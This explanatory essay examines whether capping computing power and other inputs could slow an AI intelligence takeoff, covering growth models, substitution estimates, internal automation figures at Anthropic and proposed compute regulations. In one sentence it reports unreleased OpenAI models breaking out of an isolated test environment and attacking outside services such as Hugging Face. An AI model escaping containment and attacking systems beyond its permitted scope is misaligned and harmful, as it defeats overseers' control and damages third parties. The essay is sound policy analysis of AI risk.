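# Could limiting the inputs to AI research slow an intelligence takeoff, and would anyone choose to do it?

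## What a takeoff is, what feeds it, and the two claims in dispute

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Guesses about its length vary widely. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say the shift from progress driven by people to progress driven by AI could take anywhere from months to decades. A takeoff might be short because AI systems can do AI research. A system that helps build its successor makes that successor arrive sooner, and the successor may then help more.

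Some people in the field want to slow a takeoff deliberately. One way would be *throttling*, which means limiting an input to AI research, such as computing power, so that progress slows without necessarily stopping. The usual objection is that nobody would do it, because any company or country that held back would lose the lead to one that did not. Whether throttling would work is a separate dispute from whether anyone would choose to do it.

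### Good's argument and what it leaves open

The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded, in the passage that Davidson and colleagues quote, that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make."

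Good's argument depends on a step he did not spell out, which is that the process has to repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the first system has to build a second, and the second a third, with each a better builder than the one before. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) doubt that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even a machine that could do all of AI research might not set one off, because improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may run short of something that cleverer AI can't supply. History gives their doubt some support, since steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort.

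Writers now call the loop *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), though they disagree about how much AI must do on its own for the term to apply. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no such system exists yet. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term to everything from people doing nearly all the work to people doing none of it. The wider usage is better for thinking about limits, because a limit can take effect long before people stop taking part. In that usage, RSI is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. It comes in degrees, and it is "full" when no human takes part.

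The loop can speed up progress once, or it can make progress keep accelerating. Suppose an improvement of a certain size used to take a company two years, and AI tools cut that to one. If every later improvement of the same size also takes a year, the speed-up was a one-off. If the next one takes nine months and the one after that six, progress is accelerating. An *intelligence explosion* is RSI that keeps accelerating like this instead of fading out. A *software intelligence explosion* does so through better algorithms and training methods alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

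Whether a speed-up turns into acceleration depends on returns. If doubling the research input more than doubles what comes out, the next doubling starts from a stronger position and arrives sooner. If output less than doubles, the gains peter out. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone clears this bar at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. (Some of the growth models run to infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone takes that literally; *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting some time before then.)

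### What AI research runs on

Anyone who wants to slow AI research by limiting its inputs has to find an input they can both count and withhold. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the figures below, which mainly concern *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Davidson and colleagues supplied the figure for training time. Who could withhold each input is a matter of judgement.

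| Input | What outsiders can count | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Total staff, which grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025; the number of actual researchers is less clear | Hardly anyone, since people change employers and countries |
| AI researchers (copies of a model doing research) | Very little; developers publish almost nothing about the computing power they spend this way | The developer, by keeping a model off research work |
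| Chips | The world's AI computing capacity, which grows about 3.3-fold a year | Chip makers, exporting states, data-centre owners |
| Electricity | The supply to each large site | Grid operators and planning authorities |
| Data | Almost nothing; even estimates of spending are scarce | Hardly anyone, since data copies easily |
| Money | Revenue, and whatever companies disclose to investors | Investors, in principle |
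| Time for experiments | About three months to train a leading new model, on a 2025 estimate | Anyone able to impose a wait |

Limits on AI research usually target chips, partly because developers use them in three ways: to train new models, to run experiments, and to run existing models as researchers. The third use matters more as research is automated, because work that moves from people to models requires chips. In one Anthropic project, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling of possible performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people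 had chosen the problem and the scoring. Still, the computing budget for this kind of work is more or less the labour budget.

Chips are also physical objects, so nobody can copy them like a dataset or an idea. Their supply chain runs through a few countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A new factory takes years to build, so a developer that lost its supply could not quickly make its own. A limit could also start with data centres instead of chip makers. Local opposition in the United States ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though most of the objectors presumably had no view on takeoff.

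Counting chips is much easier than knowing what they are being used for, though. The same hardware can serve customers one hour and train a new model the next. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan object that a proposed ban on AI data centres would slow AI research but also block computing power that the rest of the economy wants. The effect of a *compute cap*, a ceiling on computing power, depends on what it covers. In 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and training that never directly shaped a public product. A cap on the size of a single training run would leave most of this computing alone, while a cap on *research compute* would cover the experiments, the AI systems doing research and the training of frontier models.

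A fixed cap on chips becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. On one common estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips could do after one year what would previously have taken three times as many. That assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more chips to test them on, and researchers disagree about whether they would.

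### How far the loop had closed by late 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and describe its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed tracking three things: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic used a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI trends. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, a model handles large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the model "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

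Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but none of it had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these shares from internal records such as Slack messages, so they depend on how the company classifies its own work, but such a steep rise is hard to explain by classification alone.

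Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to the company's stock-market filing, which Rai summarised in November in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Over the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as Anthropic conceded in June about a smaller figure.

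A better measure came in November from METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic with access to training data, computing figures, unreleased results and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and judged that growth in computing power did not explain it.

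The gains look smaller when the measure is closer to actual research progress. Code per engineer is up 45-fold, some employees told informal polls in October that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, and actual progress has about doubled. Much of the difference seems to come from waiting for people. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Judgement is scarce too. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. Where the human's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

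METR's twofold figure deserves some caution. Anthropic could censor the report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual. METR also warned that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the gain, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Fist and Khan point out that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August, but that was before METR finished its work, and the index tracks public results rather than one company's unreleased ones.

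A company can move at twice its old speed and still be nowhere near an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September whether the loop was strong enough to sustain acceleration with no growth in staff or chips from outside. Their test multiplies three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort (about 1);
- how much research effort rises when models get better (unknown);
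- how much better models get when algorithms improve (about 6.5, on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score).

If the product exceeds one, progress feeds on itself. For that to happen, the unknown quantity has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds up their work about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

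The margin is thinner than it looks, because the value of 1 for the first quantity assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the same paper lists another estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold lowers the bar to about 7% a point, which 9% clears. Research effort has probably also grown faster since those estimates, which would raise the bar again. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and expect the feedback to strengthen. The calculation supports little more than the conclusion that, on the central numbers, the bar has not yet been cleared.

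### Why anyone would want a slower takeoff

Fast progress in AI capabilities does not automatically speed up the work that makes those capabilities safe. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand what is happening and respond could all fall behind. Courts, regulators and elections do not speed up when AI research does. A faster takeoff also leaves less chance to learn from mistakes. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. People could study that incident before much stronger models existed. If jumps in capability came every week, as Fist and Khan think possible under automated research, the next generation of models would be running before anyone had finished investigating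 an incident with the last one. A faster takeoff would also widen the gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind, which would affect who holds power.

Extra time helps only if someone uses it. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint. Delay could also postpone the new medicines and cheap robotic labour that advanced AI might bring. Fist and Khan answer that developers could move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and into spreading existing AI through the economy, rather than leave them idle.

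In 2026, *pacing* caught on as the word for deliberately slowing frontier progress so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies used it in an open letter. Throttling is pacing by limiting inputs. Unlike a halt, which would cut an input to zero, throttling reduces it and can later increase it again. Release rules govern when the public may use a model. Developers already use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, and the feedback loop runs during that time. A strict release rule with no limit on internal use could therefore leave a takeoff unchanged while letting the public see less of it.

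### The two arguments

The case for throttling has three premises.

1. The speed of a takeoff depends on inputs that someone can limit.
2. Limits on those inputs would bind, so that developers could neither evade them nor make up for them with something else.
3. The time gained would not be lost again afterwards.

If all three premises hold, limiting inputs delays a takeoff. Anthropic casts some doubt on the second by observing that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The third concerns *overhang*, the progress that a limit holds back but that developers could recover quickly once the limit ends or someone evades it. While a cap lasts, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep collecting ideas. If developers then need only six months after a two-year cap to reach where they would have been anyway, the cap has still caused some delay, but much less than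 two years.

The objection is about motives.

1. Whoever slows alone loses.
2. Every company and government knows this.
3. No authority can bind them all.
4. So nobody slows.

Anthropic's conduct illustrates the second premise. In June it wrote that an effective slowdown would likely be a good thing, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. By November, Rai reports, it was telling investors in a filing that the computing power it uses internally keeps "accelerating our pace of development" and strengthens its lead. This need not be hypocrisy, since a company that believed all three premises would behave the same way.

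However, the conclusion follows only if each actor would rather have an unmanageably fast takeoff than lose its lead. The argument also treats slowing as all or nothing, when a company a year ahead could give up a month and still lead. The two arguments are connected here as well, because the more strongly speed depends on the limited inputs, the better limiting them works and the more anyone who tries it alone loses. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If that is sincere, the third premise matters most, and Anthropic's worry about it is time, since earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

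## How the speed of self-improvement depends on computing power

The first premise in the case for throttling is that the speed of a takeoff depends on inputs someone can limit. This looks fairly safe for computing power (*compute* for short), since less of it means slower progress in every growth model discussed below. The models differ on how much slower, and on whether a limit could prevent an intelligence explosion or only delay it.

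In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort the next improvement takes. Growth speeds up when optimization power rises faster than recalcitrance. Once AI systems do the improving, optimization power rises as they become more intelligent. Compute adds to optimization power because AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments. But working out what would happen if nine-tenths of the chips went away takes a more detailed equation than this one.

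### When compute only stretches the timetable

The economist Charles Jones proposed a suitable one in 1995, to describe how research produces ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* restates it for AI:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful thinking a given chip can do. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
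- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and reflects how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way.
- β (beta) is above zero and reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as a company can hire. AI researchers are different, because their number depends on how many chips there are and how efficiently the software uses them. So L = C · A, where C is compute. Putting that into the equation gives

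dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

A now has a larger exponent because better software means more AI researchers. If the exponent is exactly 1, software improves at a steady percentage rate, and if it is above 1, that rate rises over time. So with compute fixed, an explosion requires λ to be larger than β, meaning the benefit of extra AI researchers must outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

That condition does not depend on C. Cutting compute to a tenth divides the right-hand side by 10^λ at every level of A, so the software passes through the same levels in the same order, but each step takes 10^λ times as long. The cut would therefore delay an explosion without preventing it. The table shows the slowdown for three values of λ, which are illustrative rather than measured.

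| Cut in compute | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.78 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 1.4 times slower | 1.7 times slower | 1.9 times slower |
| To a tenth | 3 times slower | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
| To a hundredth | 10 times slower | 36 times slower | 63 times slower |

A low λ makes the cut less effective. If AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, losing nine-tenths of them slows progress by much less than nine-tenths.

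Cutting computing power earlier also adds more time, because the cut multiplies whatever time is left. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold cut made with a year left in the takeoff adds a little over two years. The same cut made with a month left adds only about two months.

(This equation describes more AI labour, not smarter AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also spend effort on making the systems more intelligent.)

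### Is the exponent above one?

Researchers can tell whether λ or β is larger without measuring them separately. When software improves at a steady rate, the equation implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. If software doubles faster than the research workforce, λ is larger than β.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the number of researchers was growing. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. Forethought estimated that the compute needed to train or run a language model of a given ability halves about every six months. That is midway between eight months for training, which leaves out gains made after the main training run, and about four months for running a model, which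 includes some savings that don't come from software. Forethought concluded that software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which in the model means that progress accelerates.

The comparison is weak because it counts only researchers. Developers were also buying chips for experiments, and some of the progress must have come from those chips. The researchers therefore deserve less credit, and adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the comparison suggests. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tried to correct for this by modelling research input as L^α · C^(1−α), where C now means only the compute for experiments and α is the weight on labour. Acceleration then requires λα, not just λ, to exceed β. The corrected estimates of λα/β ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.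 Because that range is wide and the median is only slightly above the threshold of 1, the paper's estimated chance of acceleration was about 60%, which is close to even odds.

Forethought's model assumes that compute stops growing on the day AI takes over all the research. Forethought still gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. On this view, stopping the growth of compute would not be enough to prevent a very fast takeoff.

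A deep cut in research compute would slow progress more. The paper assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would at first make software progress about eight times faster (with a range from 2 to 32), so the first doubling would take about 11 days. If all research compute were cut to a tenth, software would at first improve at about its pre-automation pace if λ = 0.9, and about two and a half times as fast as that if λ = 0.5.

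That arithmetic assumes the cut reduces the computing power for running the AIs that do the research as well as for their experiments. Cutting only the experiments would slow progress much less. Human AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of a fast takeoff, guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would progress 40% more slowly. That is 1.7 times slower, well below even the smallest slowdown the table gives for a tenfold cut. Human researchers don't run on the company's chips, so a cap would slow an automated laboratory more.

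In Forethought's own kind of model, the amount of hardware determines whether AI becomes very powerful in one year or eight. I therefore disagree with Forethought's remark that, if a software explosion is possible, "hardware constraints are irrelevant" to AI becoming very powerful very quickly.

### Compute that grows along with the software

The scenarios so far hold compute fixed, at either a high or a low level. In reality it grows, partly because AI makes money. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips are used to make better AI. They expect this loop to be slower than the one through software, but say it is already operating at the level of individual companies.

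To include the effect of better software on the number of chips, suppose compute grows in proportion to A^s, where a larger s means a stronger effect. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ(1+s) − β. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, freezing compute (s = 0) gives an exponent of 0.9, so progress slows over time. If s is 0.5 instead, the exponent is 1.15 and progress accelerates.

Freezing compute and cutting it have different effects, even in a model where the level of compute doesn't determine whether progress accelerates. A cut delays progress, while a freeze breaks the loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute. A cap can do both. If software improvement alone falls slightly short of the threshold for acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues' central estimates suggested it did in September 2026, breaking that loop could turn acceleration into a slowdown.

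### When compute sets a ceiling

All of this assumes that enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, which may not be true. Someone with a hundred brilliant ideas for training a model still has to run experiments to find out which ones work.

Economists describe such cases with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. It combines compute and labour into one quantity, research effort:

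effort = [α · C^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α now applies to compute, which again means compute for experiments. The key parameter, ρ (rho), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if ρ is negative, meaning each is of limited use without the other, and substitutes if ρ is positive. When ρ is zero, the function becomes the earlier L^α · C^(1−α) form with the weights swapped.

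If α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, and labour and compute both equal 1, then effort is also 1. Ten times the labour raises effort to 1.82, and a hundred times raises it to 1.98. Effort approaches 2 as labour grows without limit. Halving the compute lowers this ceiling to 1, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers would achieve only as much as the original team did with the original chips.

If ideas keep getting harder to find, a ceiling on research effort is enough to stop an explosion, because the difficulty keeps rising and the effort doesn't. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if compute and labour are substitutes, a software explosion requires the familiar condition that λ is greater than β. If they are complements, it requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, progress would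 explode with human researchers alone, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

What a cap on compute can achieve depends on whether compute and research labor are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a software explosion may still happen with compute frozen. If they are complements, AI researchers can speed up progress only to a limit that more chips alone can raise, so a cap that blocks those chips prevents the explosion. The lower the cap, the slower the remaining progress.

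### What the developers' own spending suggests

Which model is right depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1−ρ), which could in principle be measured. The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from what AI developers buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to salaries over the years. If developers respond by buying far more compute per employee, they are presumably treating the two as interchangeable. If they keep that ratio about the same, they presumably need both.

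The data consist of 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024. A plain comparison of compute and staff gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so compute and labour look highly substitutable, and a software explosion is at least possible.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, rather than just compute. Those models keep growing, so such experiments get more expensive even as each calculation gets cheaper. The elasticity was −0.10 when they measured research compute relative to the compute used for training. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra labour achieves nothing without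 extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions. The plain version has better data, but adding training compute to the analysis reversed the conclusion, which shouldn't have changed if the plain version were correct.

Both estimates are less reliable than they look, because the data behind them are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means that the number of such experiments never changes. A fixed ratio also puts the same training-compute figure on both sides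 of that second calculation, so its close fit is not very impressive. Staff numbers included people in operations and product teams, and many of the salaries came from job postings and similar sources.

Both of them later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the results inconclusive in its paper. That seems right to me. Cunningham's team also suggests a better test, in which developers would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how far each gets. That would be expensive, but it would be cheaper to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

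### How low is the ceiling?

Without good data on AI research, sceptics of a software explosion have borrowed numbers from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to this argument. It first calculates the maximum speed at which software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's chips. The last column below adds the maximum that would remain after a tenfold cut in compute. Speeds are multiples of the current pace, and α is 0.5 throughout.

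| ρ | Maximum speed, compute fixed | Maximum speed after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 3.2 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 102 |
| 0 | No maximum | No maximum |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought gives several reasons to think AI research is less constrained than that:

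- The estimates come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. A software explosion would change it by many factors of ten.
- They measure the effect of *more* workers. They don't cover workers who get smarter or think faster.
- They mostly look at the short run. Given time, people find ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of, and fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.
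- What matters is the number of experiments, and more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips.
- Developers don't need every route to better AI to work. If large experiments are scarce, they can try small ones, or better data, or better tools around an existing model.

Sceptics can respond to the point about efficiency with the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Better algorithms don't make those experiments more plentiful. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If they were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't.

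I find this the best argument on the list, but Whitfill and Wu's data cannot test it because they assume the number of large experiments stays constant. There is also some evidence against it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that, in the main phase of training, algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models and only about 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from the size of the models, and a developer limited to small models would get less of it.

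Forethought also thinks that trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software improve more than ten times faster than people do today. It considers even a limit of 30 times rather unlikely, so it estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is mostly intuition, informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. Forethought admits that a sceptic could simply accept a low limit, and it calls its work a rough research note.

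If Forethought's range for ρ is right, the exact value within it makes little difference until the labour supply has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute would barely restrain the early part of an explosion but might well stop the later part. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite the compute bottleneck. It defines an explosion as gaining the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year from software alone.

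The last column of the table is more encouraging for throttling. A tenfold cut in computing power lowers the maximum speed from 32 times today's pace to about 3 times if ρ is −0.2, but still allows a hundredfold speed-up if ρ is −0.1. A deep cap could therefore hold progress to a pace that institutions might cope with at one end of Forethought's preferred range for ρ, but not at the other, and no one can tell from existing data which end is closer to the true value.

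### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Both kinds of model ignore the time an improvement takes to pass through the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay and borrows an idea from epidemiology. Just as a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person, AI progress amplifies itself if each gain in research ability produces more than one further gain of the same size. Burtsev's "reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback, times the share of it that survives testing and integration into the next system, divided by the rate at which research gets harder.

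Compute isn't in that formula either, because more chips speed up the feedback but also use up the easy ideas faster, and the two effects cancel. So progress can be fast without amplifying itself if enough people and chips are behind it, and self-amplifying progress can look ordinary. If progress slows after compute is capped, that therefore doesn't show that it has stopped amplifying itself.

The delay adds a complication that should worry anyone relying on a cut. When research is already very intensive, the time for one trip round the loop becomes the limit, and a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number per trip, however many chips there are. Suppose the number is 2 and a trip takes six months. Solving Burtsev's equation shows what happens if research activity falls to a tenth:

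- If it started at a very high level (20 a year in the model's units), self-amplification becomes only about 1.7 times slower.
- If it started at a tenth of that level, the same proportional cut makes it about 4.5 times slower.

So the first cuts to an intensive research programme may buy less time than the simple equation promises, because they remove activity that was waiting for the next system anyway. Adding delay to the loop directly would work differently. (According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth toward infinity is impossible unless the time round the loop shrinks toward zero.)

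Burtsev notes that compute can matter in other ways. More compute may shorten the loop, since models train faster on more chips, or it may allow more AI-generated ideas to be tested and used in the next system. In either case, a cap weakens the feedback, and speed and self-amplification are no longer cleanly separate. I expect this to happen in practice, at least with deep cuts in compute.

A physical limit on compute can also hold back progress that the software would otherwise allow. In one set of simulations, Burtsev compared the compute available when software reached human level with the compute needed to run it at that level. With eight times as much as needed, the limit had no effect. With twice as much, it slowed progress from human level to far beyond it. With only three-quarters of what was needed, it also delayed reaching human level. A loose cap therefore has no effect at first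 and starts to matter just when the systems become most capable, which may be a reasonable time for it to do so.

Another simulation compared ways of organising research across several competitors. In an open network, where advances passed freely between three developers, going from human-level to far superhuman AI took 2.8 years. In a global race with 50% more research effort but weaker sharing, it took 4.4 years. At the start, no developer in either case had a reproduction number above 1 on its own, but the exchange of ideas raised the network's combined number above 1. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so the results are not forecasts. Still, a cap might slow progress less than intended if developers responded to a shortage of chips by sharing more of what they learn.

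### Experiments that take time anyway

Perhaps no policy is needed to slow a takeoff, because the time it takes to test ideas will slow it anyway. Luuk (2026) makes roughly this argument in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. However intelligent a system is, it has to test its ideas. Intelligence helps it choose what to test, but doesn't speed up the physical processes a test depends on, such as the growth of cells in a dish.

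Luuk built a simulation in which an agent tests hypotheses from a pool, some useful and some worthless. A more intelligent agent picks the best available hypothesis more often, and otherwise picks at random. Each test takes the same amount of time however intelligent the agent is. An agent that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time can be at most nine times faster than one that does so 10% of the time, and in the simulations it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times faster. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took 1 unit.

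The last comparison shows why the argument is less reassuring about software. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, because trial and error can be quick and run in parallel. AI research is mostly digital, though some of its experiments are slow, especially training a new leading model. But as Forethought points out, better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, and a developer could use those savings to finish sooner instead of training something bigger. The natural delay may be substantial at the start of a takeoff and shrink as it goes on.

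Luuk also thinks governments should concentrate on what AI systems are allowed to do and know, not on limiting how intelligent they are. His simulations don't really support the case against limiting intelligence, and he concedes that lower intelligence substantially delays progress in every scenario he ran. He argues that in a fast takeoff, nobody can reduce a system's intelligence faster than it improves itself, while in a slow one, there is also time for the other safeguards to work. But the fast-takeoff argument applies only to someone who starts when the takeoff is already under way. A compute cap, like the access controls Luuk favours, can be in place beforehand.

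His central point supports the case for throttling. If testing limits the speed of progress, then limiting the tests is a good way to slow it down, and AI researchers run their tests on chips. A developer with a tenth of the compute has to run fewer experiments at once, run smaller ones, or wait longer for each result. Biologists already face that sort of delay because their cultures take time to grow, but in AI research somebody would have to impose it.

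## Capping the computing power used for AI research

Capping research compute is the most direct way to impose such a delay. Regulators would first have to tell research compute apart from compute used for external inference, which means running finished models for paying customers.

Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes that a regulator add up every calculation a company performs for research in a year, including failed runs. Unclear cases would count if the company controls the computing power and the results help its research. Running a model to write training data for the next model would therefore count, while running one to help the finance department presumably wouldn't. Companies already track their computing closely. An auditor could roughly check their figures by subtracting customer use from the total, although a dishonest company could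 record research as customer use.

### Capping research or capping one training run

A company under a cap would still decide how to divide its remaining computing power. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so after a tenfold cut the company could have trained a model of the same size only by giving up every experiment. It would more likely have trained smaller models, or spread the training over more months, and kept some experiments going. A company might cut back on AI agents first, because if they already produce more ideas than it can test, running fewer of them would do little to slow its research.

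Some proposals limit the size of a model's training instead. Keep the Future Human, for example, favours a hard cap on the computation that goes into one neural network, together with a rate limit. A cap on training is easier to police, because a company would struggle to disguise one enormous training job. But developers could use the rest of their research compute to find algorithms that get more out of a training run of the permitted size.

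Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that delaying a large pretraining run has little effect by itself. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that if a company delays a pretraining run by six weeks while the rest of its research continues, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later in the median case. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

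A permanent cap on run size, if strict enough, would also cause researchers to miss methods that work only in large models. Calero gives the example of reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. No amount of experimenting would have made this work well in a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### Minimum shares, caps and taxes

A government can also limit research compute from the other side, by fixing how much a company must spend on something else. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes this among four options for American regulators:

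- a temporary halt to improving frontier models, for instance by making companies spend all their computing power on outside customers;
- minimum shares for other uses, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research;
- an age limit, perhaps nine months, on the models that companies use for AI research;
- a ceiling on the risk each company may run, with independent assessors estimating that risk.

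The group would try these measures roughly in this order, from easiest to hardest, but would choose either the minimum shares or the age limit. The halt needs almost no preparation, but it would not stop all progress. A company could stockpile AI-generated data for later training, and its staff could keep making models cheaper to run.

Requiring a minimum share of computing power to go to outside customers takes more policing. A company could get a customer to generate training data with its models and send the data back, or it could train on the records of what customers do. The AI Futures Project would ban both, and would give auditors the same access as a trusted employee so they could check that the outside use is genuine.

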